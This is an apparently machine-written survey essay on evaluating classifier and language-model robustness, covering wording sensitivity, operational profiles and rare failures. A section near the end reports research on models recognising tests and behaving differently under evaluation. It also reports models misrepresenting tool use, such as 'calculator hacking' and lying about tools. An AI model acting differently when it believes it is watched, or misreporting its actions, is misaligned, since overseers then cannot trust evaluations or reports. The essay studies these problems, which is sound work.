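| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 54.5% | 22.5% | 89.3% | 46.9% |
| | Reweighted | 53.5% | 17.5% | 90.8% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.6% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| | Reweighted | 50.0% | 17.3% | 92.3% | 67.1% |

The new method had the highest noise scores of all the methods tested, including several other kinds of adversarial training. Its lead over the next best was at most 0.3 percentage points at a noise level of 0.1, and between 0.3 and 3.5 points at 0.2. It still ranked first at 0.2 when the scores were multiplied by accuracy. Under attack, however, it scored 5 to 15 points lower than PGD training. The tests didn't include a network trained on plain noise, the natural comparison given the theory.

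It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Removing them lowered the score at a noise level of 0.2 from 67.1% to 64.0% for WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-100, but made no real difference for ResNet-18 on the same images. Adding them to PGD training helped in some cases and hurt in others. Because β = 0.001 makes the weights nearly equal, some of these differences may just be variation between training runs.

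### Does one kind of robustness bring the other?

For a single image, adversarial robustness guarantees probabilistic robustness. If no permitted perturbation causes an error, random noise within the same limit can't cause one either. The reverse isn't true, since an image can be classified correctly under almost all random noise and still have an adversarial example nearby.

This guarantee explains only part of the benefit of adversarial training. In PRBench, the PGD network withstood the attacks on fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images, yet it was right on 99.6% of noisy copies of the images it classified correctly. This is probably because adversarial training moves the boundary away from many images, but not far enough to stop every attack. Resisting random noise takes only a small fraction of that distance.

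Adversarial training usually makes correct predictions more stable in noise, but it also leaves fewer predictions correct before noise is added. Whether accuracy on noisy images rises depends on the strength of the noise and on the architecture. Training on noise gives almost no protection against a strong attack. Even among adversarially trained networks, the one that is most stable in noise can be among the easiest to attack, as the reweighted method shows, so an evaluator who cares about both kinds of robustness has to measure them separately.

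## How much do ordinary changes of wording move today's language models?

A general language model such as GPT-5 acts as a classifier when its prompt (the text it receives) contains an instruction to choose among fixed answers. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave models a question, four numbered options and an instruction to reply with only the number of the correct one. They counted the most probable token as the answer. Free-form answers can be treated in much the same way if someone grades each one as correct, incorrect or not attempted, because the grade then serves as the label.

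Hahn and colleagues redraw words, which often changes the true label, whereas rewording a question keeps the label the same. "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and "What's the nearest planet to the Sun?" have the same answer, and numbering the options instead of lettering them doesn't change it. Either change is a distribution-respecting perturbation if people would plausibly write the new version. Task sensitivity is zero here, so a model that answers the two versions differently must be wrong at least once.

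Such tests can't detect excessive invariance. Six of the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested had almost identical accuracies on each of six tests, between 22% and 27%. This would happen if they always picked the same option, which would make them perfectly stable but useless. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51) but more accurate among larger ones (0.79).

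### Three kinds of score

The closest counterpart of average sensitivity is the share of rewordings that change the answer:

flip rate = the mean over questions of (rewordings that get a different answer from the original) / (rewordings tried)

Many studies instead report the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer. This share grows with the number of rewordings. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the share would be 23% with five rewordings and 92% with fifty. The share is therefore closer to a worst-case measure than to an average, and studies that use different numbers of rewordings aren't directly comparable.

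A second kind of score looks at accuracy over the whole test. The usual version is the performance spread:

spread = highest accuracy under any prompt − lowest accuracy under any prompt

Some researchers use the standard deviation of the accuracies instead. Either measure can miss a lot of instability, because accuracy stays the same when a new wording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

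The third kind uses the model's probabilities. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take several versions of a prompt, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and the model's response to each, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. They then measure how much the probability of each response changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it:

index = the mean over all pairs *i* ≠ *j* of |log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) − log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)| / (number of tokens in *y*ⱼ)

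Suppose a model answers "A" to two wordings of the same question, with a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The flip rate is 0, but the index is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Now suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.4 and "B" 0.6 under the second wording, and gives "B" 0.1 under the first. The answer changes from "A" to "B", and the index rises to the mean of log(0.9/0.4) and log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.30.

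The index can detect a drop in a model's confidence before the answer changes. However, computing it requires access to the model's probabilities, and Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that two responses with the same meaning can have very different probabilities.

They tried 60 versions of each prompt on eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, changing the template (the fixed text and layout around the question) had by far the largest effect. For Llama-3-8B, the index was 1.11 for template changes and 0.11 for rewordings. On open-ended requests, rewording had the largest effect for six of the eight models.

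### The early alarm about formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that changing only the format of prompts with a few solved examples could move LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions didn't remove the sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so comparing models under a single arbitrary format could be misleading. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between examples shifted accuracy by 30 points.

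*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues, who tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another 2024 study, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat produced scores 45 points apart.

Researchers disagreed about whether larger models were more stable. *ProSA* (2024) measured sensitivity separately for each question. According to a summary in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), it found that larger models were more robust and that models tended to be more stable when they were more confident in their output. Chatterjee and colleagues found that more parameters didn't necessarily make a model more stable, but that adding even one solved example to the prompt nearly always did.

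### Stable scores, unstable answers

Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, leaving the options alone. On average, models' answers varied with the wording on 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the test. Most models also lost accuracy, possibly because they had seen the original wording in training. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

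Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their paraphrases more thoroughly. They used a language model to verify that each paraphrase called for exactly the same information as the original, and a second program to check that the two implied each other. People also reviewed about 1,250 pairs and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent. The 13 models answered freely instead of choosing from options, and the researchers turned off random sampling so that it couldn't cause differences between answers.

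The table shows how often the most common result across all versions of a question differed from the result for the original wording. The last column gives the share of questions for which GPT-4.1 had at least two different results.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, any difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 21.8% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 16.5% | 16.4% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
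| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.7% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 17.2% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's most common result differed from its first on 13.9% of questions, but using the most common result instead changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. For the small model Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, the two differed on 23% of questions, but accuracy didn't change.

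Stability again needs to be compared with accuracy. On SimpleQA, the result for Llama-3.1-8B differed on only 2.6% of questions, far fewer than for GPT-4.1. But the model declined to answer about 95% of the questions, which left little room for its results to change.

### Has sensitivity fallen?

Sensitivity to wording has fallen on tasks that models have nearly mastered. In the table, GPT-4.1 is more stable than GPT-3.5 on every test, and by the largest factor on the two mathematics tests, where it gets about 94% of questions right. Within the Qwen 3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models were more stable, and that letting a model reason at length before answering also helped. Instability was greatest for models of middling ability. This makes sense, since a model's results can't vary much on questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

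Newer models still have trouble with untidy text. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice tests in four ways. They introduced typos and other word-level errors, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, added material such as an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o reword the questions. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind.

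| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Added material | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Rewording did little harm except to GPT-5, which might have done better with more reasoning. Word-level errors hurt every model, and the newest and most capable models weren't clearly better at handling them. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy, but reduced the average loss from the three most harmful word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

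Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into a part due to differences in difficulty between questions and a part due to different results on different versions of the same question. The second part was about half of the total for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. A high share may just mean that the test has become easy. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 questions correctly in exactly half of their versions. If it always gets the other 90 right, the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the 10 inconsistent questions contribute 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 53%. If it always gets 45 of the 90 right and the rest wrong, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the same 10 questions contribute only 10%.

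Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models acted as agents, using tools to answer research questions or handle customers' requests. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task's instructions, and the score was

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on the originals, capped at 1

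An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 76% would score 0.95. This score is a ratio of two averages, so it too misses changes that cancel out. Robustness varied widely between models, and the latest ones showed "modest improvements". The customer-service test also had only 26 tasks, so small differences between models may not mean much there.

### Wording or chance?

A model can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends running the unchanged prompt repeatedly and checking that a change of wording has a larger effect than rerunning does. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so their variance figures may include some chance variation. Faghih and colleagues largely avoided the problem by removing random sampling. That may not be enough for agents, since Rabanser and colleagues turned sampling off where they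 could, and the same agent still often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another.

Chance variation can also hide the effect of wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that if a model often contradicts itself on an identical prompt, rewording the prompt cannot make it much less consistent.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared the effects of repeating and rewording questions about bird flu taken from online discussions. Each question had five reformulations, and each model answered every prompt 30 times. The average similarity in meaning between answers was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, both for repeated prompts and for reformulations. This suggests that the general content of open-ended answers is quite stable. But two long answers can be very similar overall and still contradict each other on an important fact,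 so the result doesn't conflict with the high flip rates on factual questions.

### Is the scoring to blame?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A common method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Another searches the model's reply for an answer in a fixed format. Either method can mark a right answer wrong because the model expressed it in an unexpected way, and changing the prompt template can change how often this happens.

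Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six tests, using 12 prompt templates for each test. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models was 0.30 under rigid scoring and 0.92 with the judge. On a mathematics test where the rigid scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, the two scoring methods agreed closely.

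*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports the argument with a different kind of evidence. Giving each answer option several phrasings and scoring the best one narrowed the gaps between models' results on English and Spanish versions of the same tests.

This is strong evidence that the largest swings in accuracy come more from the scoring than from the models. But some replies still changed between right and wrong when the template changed. Hua and colleagues had people grade the replies to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The replies were all right or all wrong for only 73% of questions. The figure was 86% for ARC-Challenge but 52% for GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

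These results are compatible with the tiny standard deviation, because accuracy can stay nearly constant while many individual answers change with the template. Suppose 14% of the questions in a 1,000-question test are unstable, as in the human check of Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, and that the model has an independent 50% chance of answering each of these 140 correctly under any template. It will get about 70 of them right each time, with a standard deviation of √140/2, or about six questions. That is 0.6% of the test, almost exactly the spread that Hua and colleagues measured.

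The findings of Faghih and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their models gave free-form answers, and the grading accepted equivalent ones, so rigid matching probably doesn't explain the changes. Lunardi and colleagues did use rigid scoring, but they reworded only the question and kept the options and instructions the same, which leaves less room for formatting errors. The losses from padding in *Brittlebench* are more doubtful, since quotation marks around a prompt could easily affect how a small model formats its reply.

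A language model used as a judge is itself sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* found that rephrasing a judge's instructions reduced its agreement with itself by more than chance could explain. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found no feature of the instructions, such as length or choice of verb, that reliably made different judges agree. These findings probably don't overturn the result of Hua and colleagues, because replacing their judge with a different model hardly changed the scores for ARC-Challenge, and the judge's verdicts closely matched those of people.

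### Do people write like this?

Almost all the rewordings in these studies come from language models, which tend to write complete, tidy sentences. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such rewording may make questions easier by standardising the language, and Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases may not cover the variety of real use.

Real queries can look very different from polished paraphrases. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examined 1,000 queries to a Danish system that searches documents to answer questions. Only 21% were well-formed sentences, 40% were strings of keywords and 9% were single words. The median length was 5.5 words, compared with 14 for conversational questions that a language model generated. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) also found that real users of such a system wrote short, direct queries, often just a phrase. People may write more fully to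 a general chatbot, but polished paraphrases aren't a good sample of what every system receives.

Some of the cruder changes may be more realistic. People make typos, and one word-level change in *Brittlebench* deletes common words such as "the", which makes a question look more like a keyword query. Few people put stray quotation marks around a whole prompt, so tests that add them are weaker evidence about everyday use.

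Faghih and colleagues argue that real users' wording varies more than their paraphrases do, so instability in use is probably at least as great as in their tests. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and such small variations may be common in use. The average flip rate in use could be lower than in the tests if most users write in ways the model handles well, or higher if most write in fragments.

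Settling this requires knowing how often people use each wording. *Say It Another Way* (2025) takes a step in this direction by basing its paraphrases on how users actually behave. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, proposes weighting the wordings as well. In symbols, the proposal amounts to

reliability = the sum over questions *d* of P(*d*) × the sum over wordings *x* of K(*x* | *d*) × P(correct | *x*)

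P(*d*) is how often a group of users asks question *d*, and K(*x* | *d*) is how often they phrase it as *x*. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three wordings and fails on a fourth. If the wordings are weighted equally, its accuracy is 75%. If they are weighted by how often users choose them, its accuracy is 99% when 1% of users choose the fourth wording and 40% when 60% do. By the same reasoning, Zhao notes that the 76-point range found by Sclar and colleagues shows how much format can matter, but not how often it causes failures in use.

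None of the experiments on recent models described here weights its rewordings by how often they occur in real use. Zhao suggests estimating these frequencies from users' edits to their own prompts, from naturally occurring alternatives, or by asking people to phrase the same request themselves. Where the frequencies are uncertain, an evaluator could report the lowest reliability under any plausible set of them, much as Wang and colleagues do for noise in images. Zhao presents this as a research programme that still needs testing against real use.

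## When can unlikely inputs be left out of an evaluation?

An evaluation that weights inputs by how often they occur gives almost no weight to the rarest ones. There are several reasons to think evaluators would lose little by dropping off-distribution inputs, which have negligible probability under the data distribution. Each reason holds only under certain conditions.

### Average accuracy barely depends on them

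Hahn and colleagues set aside strings such as "a boring, witty, seductive movie" because these strings may hardly matter for representing a function "with high average fidelity". Suppose one review in 10,000 is contradictory in this way. A simple rule that gets only those reviews wrong is 99.99% accurate, which is enough for anyone who needs 99% accuracy, however complicated it would be to classify the contradictory reviews correctly.

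This is a good argument about the complexity of a task. It takes further premises to conclude that an evaluator can ignore such inputs when judging whether a classifier is safe or reliable:

- The excluded inputs are rare in total, and not just one by one. Almost any particular 20-word review is very improbable, but such reviews together make up much of the data distribution.
- The inputs in service follow the distribution that the evaluator used, so neither attackers nor changing conditions make the excluded inputs more common.
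- Errors on the excluded inputs don't cost far more than other errors. If a classifier errs on 5% of ordinary inputs at a cost of 1 each, the expected cost per input is 0.05. Errors on one input in 10,000 at a cost of 1,000 each add 0.1, which is twice as much.
- A low failure rate is good enough, even if the classifier handles so many inputs that some rare failures are bound to happen.

All four premises are plausible for a program that sorts film reviews, but the premise about costs is much less plausible for one that looks for tumours.

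### Some inputs have no right answer

A classifier that must choose between "cat" and "dog" will give one of those labels to a picture of static. Neither label is correct, so it makes little sense to count the answer as an error.

Researchers concentrate on small perturbations partly because a program can usually grade the classifier's answers to them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an image very close to a labelled one can usually be given the same label. Most of image space is far from any labelled image, and answers there are hard to grade automatically.

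But an improbable input can still have an obvious label. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a photograph shows a hot dog. One showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The app's training data probably contained few such pictures, but people can easily tell that this one shows a dog.

Gilmer and colleagues also altered the backgrounds of MNIST digits without touching the pixels on or near the strokes. The digits remained readable, but on every digit the attack defeated the best available defence against small pixel changes. Drawing a random straight line across a digit also caused errors, after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

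Whether an input has a true label also depends on the set of labels. Static is neither a cat nor a dog, but a phone that unlocks for its owner's face should stay locked when its camera picks up static. Similarly, a voice assistant shouldn't obey a noise nobody can understand. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which devices treated such noises as commands.

An evaluator can reasonably ask several people to label the unusual inputs and leave out those for which most of them say that no label fits. Disagreement alone isn't enough reason to leave an input out, since people also disagree about ordinary reviews that mix praise and complaint. In the study by Hahn and colleagues, people could label most of the language model's altered texts, although some were very odd. Dropping every odd text would have removed many that people could label.

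### Guarding against them can cost accuracy

Networks trained on adversarially altered images are usually less accurate on unaltered ones. If the altered images never occur in use, the network loses accuracy for no benefit, and an evaluation that rewards robustness to them may lead a developer to choose the worse classifier.

In *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Kim and Wang (2022) try to avoid the loss by restricting which perturbations count. They define a "sensible" adversary using the Bayes classifier, which gives every input its most probable true label, so no classifier can be more accurate on average. The adversary may alter an input only if the Bayes classifier labels the original correctly and gives the altered version the same label.

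Kim and Wang prove that the Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error rate against this adversary, and that this rate equals its error rate on unaltered inputs. The argument is short:

1. The adversary can always leave an input alone, so no classifier has a lower error rate under attack than without one.
2. On unaltered inputs, no classifier has a lower error rate than the Bayes classifier.
3. The adversary can't cause the Bayes classifier any new errors, because the rules forbid any change that would alter its answer.

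Sensible robustness therefore doesn't conflict with accuracy, at least if the network is flexible enough to represent the Bayes classifier, but ordinary adversarial robustness can. In Kim and Wang's example, points lie in a square with sides of length 1. Points in the left half belong to class 0 and points in the right half to class 1, which is more common. Suppose 80% of points are in class 1 and an adversary can move any point by up to 0.1. The table compares two vertical boundaries.

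| Position of the boundary | Errors without an attack | Errors under an ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the Bayes classifier) | 0% | 20% |
| 0.4 (the most robust position) | 4% | 8% |

Moving the boundary to the left protects the class 1 points near the middle, but the classifier then gets some class 0 points wrong even when nobody attacks. The Bayes classifier makes no errors under a sensible attack.

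The sensible adversary can't move a point from 0.55 to 0.45, because every natural point at 0.45 belongs to class 0. But natural points do occur at 0.45, so the altered input is not unlikely. The theorem therefore justifies leaving out perturbations that change the true label, which is different from leaving out unlikely inputs.

The theorem implies that a classifier can be protected against improbable inputs without losing accuracy if a gap of at least twice the permitted perturbation separates the classes. The boundary can then run through the middle of the gap, so that the Bayes classifier also withstands every ordinary perturbation, including those that produce inputs in the gap.

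Real networks may not be flexible enough to achieve this. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers accuracy even when the perturbations are too small for people to see, and Kim and Wang suggest that limited capacity is an important reason. Their proposed training method, which doesn't require knowing the Bayes classifier, kept accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images above 90%, with accuracy under attack comparable to that of other methods. The amount of accuracy lost in making a network robust therefore depends partly on how developers train it, so it is better to measure the loss than to assume it.

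### Would anyone use these attacks?

Even a small loss of accuracy is hard to justify for protection against attacks that nobody would choose. Most defences against adversarial examples assume that the attacker receives a random natural image and can change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example.

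Putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down is a much easier way to make self-driving cars crash than subtly altering the sign, which is the attack often used to justify defences against subtle changes. It also requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs blow over in the wind too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, people who illegally stream a boxing match can avoid automatic detection by cropping the video or filming a television screen, because their viewers don't mind obvious changes.

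Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier will get an ordinary input wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this attack more likely to succeed.

One of the paper's authors, Ian Goodfellow, took a somewhat different view in a separate passage. He argued that standard test data don't necessarily reflect the conditions of use either. In most cases, it is too optimistic to assume that there will never be an attacker and too pessimistic to assume that there will always be one. If all errors are equally bad, a defence is worth using when the share of inputs that come from attackers is above

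accuracy lost without attacks / (accuracy lost without attacks + accuracy gained under attack)

In one of the paper's comparisons, this break-even share was 7.1%. For the KL-PGD network discussed earlier, which lost 7.3 percentage points on unaltered images and gained 44.8 under attack, it is 7.3/(7.3 + 44.8), or 14%. Both figures assume that attackers use exactly the kind of perturbation tested.

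### Failures in use depend on how often each input occurs

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system will receive in service its operational profile. It may differ from the distribution of the test data, because developers often collect similar numbers of examples of each class, whatever their natural frequencies. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the profile to estimate the chance that a classifier will get its next input wrong:

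failure rate = the sum over regions *i* of (the chance that an input falls in region *i*) × (the error rate in region *i*)

Here is an invented example with three regions for a classifier of traffic signs.

| Region | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| Rain or darkness | 4.9% | 2% | 0.098% |
| Snow on the sign | 0.1% | 40% | 0.040% |
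| Total | 100% | | 0.233% |

The unweighted average of the three error rates is 14%, about 60 times the actual failure rate. Halving the error rate in snow would lower the actual failure rate by 0.020 percentage points, while halving it in rain or darkness would lower it by 0.049. A developer who wants as few failures as possible should therefore probably work on rain and darkness first, although the error rate in snow is 20 times as high.

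Suppose that nobody has tested the classifier in snow. Its error rate there must be between 0% and 100%, so the total is between 0.193% and 0.293%. If the system may fail on up to 0.5% of inputs, the evaluator can skip testing in snow. If the limit is 0.2%, whether the system passes depends on its error rate in snow, so the evaluator has to test it there. In general, leaving out a set of inputs changes the estimated failure rate by at most their combined probability, so this is safe when that probability is small compared with the margin for error.

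This reasoning holds only if the profile is reliable. In a mountain town where 5% of signs have snow on them and 90.1% are in clear view, the same classifier has a failure rate of 2.2%, more than nine times as high.

Zhao and colleagues use far more than three regions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the space of inputs into cells small enough that all the inputs in a cell should have the same true label.
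2. Estimate the probability of each cell from data that represent future use. These data don't need labels, so they can come from earlier systems or simulations.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

The table shows how much the weighting changed the estimated error rate in three of their tests.

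| Data | Every cell counts equally | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting raised the estimate for the points in a square because the errors were mostly near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. It cut the MNIST estimate by about two thirds and hardly changed the CIFAR-10 estimate. So failures aren't always concentrated on rare inputs, and using a profile doesn't always make a classifier look better.

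The square had 62,500 cells, but the cell count grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For images, Zhao and colleagues compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, divided the compressed space into cells, and tested only the most probable ones. They suggest testing enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of the profile and counting the rest as failures. This can raise the estimate by as much as one percentage point, far too much for a system that must fail less than once in a thousand uses.

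Many cells contain no data and so have no known label, and for these Zhao and colleagues use the classifier's most common answer as the true label. If the classifier gets all of one of these cells wrong, the procedure counts it all as right. This may help explain why the estimate for the points in a square was only 0.49% when the error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%. The method is therefore least reliable for rare inputs, where there is little data to determine the probabilities or the labels.

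An operational profile can also guide the search for errors. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao and colleagues warn that testers may waste effort on adversarial examples that users will rarely meet. They propose looking for ones that are relatively likely to occur in use.

### Models can recognise contrived tests

Realistic inputs are also preferable when testing language models because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major developers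 did better than its predecessors.

Some of the differences in these ratings have nothing to do with testing. When Li and colleagues compared real conversations involving different AI models, which model wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's replies the most natural.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared traditional tests with real ChatGPT conversations and with simulated ones, in which a model wrote a new reply to a real user's message. GPT-5.2 wrote all the replies, and separate copies of it judged whether each transcript came from a test.

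| Transcripts | Judged to be tests | Model reasoned about how people oversee it |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Six groups of traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.8% to 76% |

The judges relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that they mistook for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

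Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it mentioned that a grader would assess the response. Mentioning a grader made the models about as cautious as describing the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. But only 21 of the 140 measured effects were statistically significant.

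The same study found that much of the models' apparent ability to recognise tests came from recognising their format. The best open model had an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. When Nayan and colleagues varied the format and the purpose of the prompts separately, the best score was only 0.622.

Evaluators can't solve the problem just by discarding answers in which a model mentions being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that distinguished tests from real prompts in all six models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this awareness, and the internal signals barely predicted which answers did. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results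 would have been unreliable.

These findings are a reason to avoid contrived tests, but not to leave out rare inputs, which can look natural. Even a common kind of request, such as a coding task, can look like an exam. Making tests more realistic seems to help. Research published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the inner workings of neural networks, found that rewriting inputs this way reduced signs that a model was treating an input as a possible test without mentioning this in its output.

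### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues use an operational profile directly in their simulated conversations. They draw the real conversations at random and count how often the new model misbehaves, rather than estimating the probability of each kind of input.

They used this method to forecast how often several GPT-5 models would misbehave after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. In 13 cases, the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, and the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. Tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before correctly predicted the direction in 7.

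For GPT-5.4, however, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software rather than to changes in what users asked.

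Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) therefore uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to forecast how often models misbehave. For three recent models, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the actual rates on average. But for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly concern agents, such as lying about the use of tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains few conversations with agents, so it is a fairly good profile for ordinary chat but a poor one for agents.

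Realistic sampling can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. They therefore recommend continuing to use other tests that look specifically for such failures.

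## When must unlikely inputs count, and how can rare failures be estimated?

A failure too rare to show up in a realistic sample can still do a lot of harm. How much depends on how often people use the classifier, which inputs they give it, and what each failure costs:

expected harm = *N* × the sum over inputs *x* of P(*x*) × F(*x*) × C(*x*)

*N* is the number of uses, P(*x*) is the chance that a use involves input *x*, F(*x*) is the chance that the classifier fails on *x*, and C(*x*) is the severity of that failure. The probability that a given use produces this failure is P(*x*) × F(*x*).

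An average over natural inputs can mislead when an attacker chooses inputs to cause failures or when the inputs in use differ from those in the test, because both change P(*x*). It can also mislead when people use the system so often that rare inputs are bound to turn up (a large *N*), or when a single failure has severe consequences (a large C(*x*)).

Suppose one input in a million is of an unusual kind, and a classifier fails on a tenth of those inputs and on no others. Its failure rate is then 1 in 10 million. The table starts from a million uses and a cost of 1,000 per failure, and shows the effect of each condition separately.

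| Condition | Uses | Share of unusual inputs | Failure rate on them | Cost per failure | Expected failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Attackers send 1 input in 1,000, and all of theirs cause failures | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unusual inputs become 100 times as common | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
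| Heavy use | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Costly failures | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 10 million | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |

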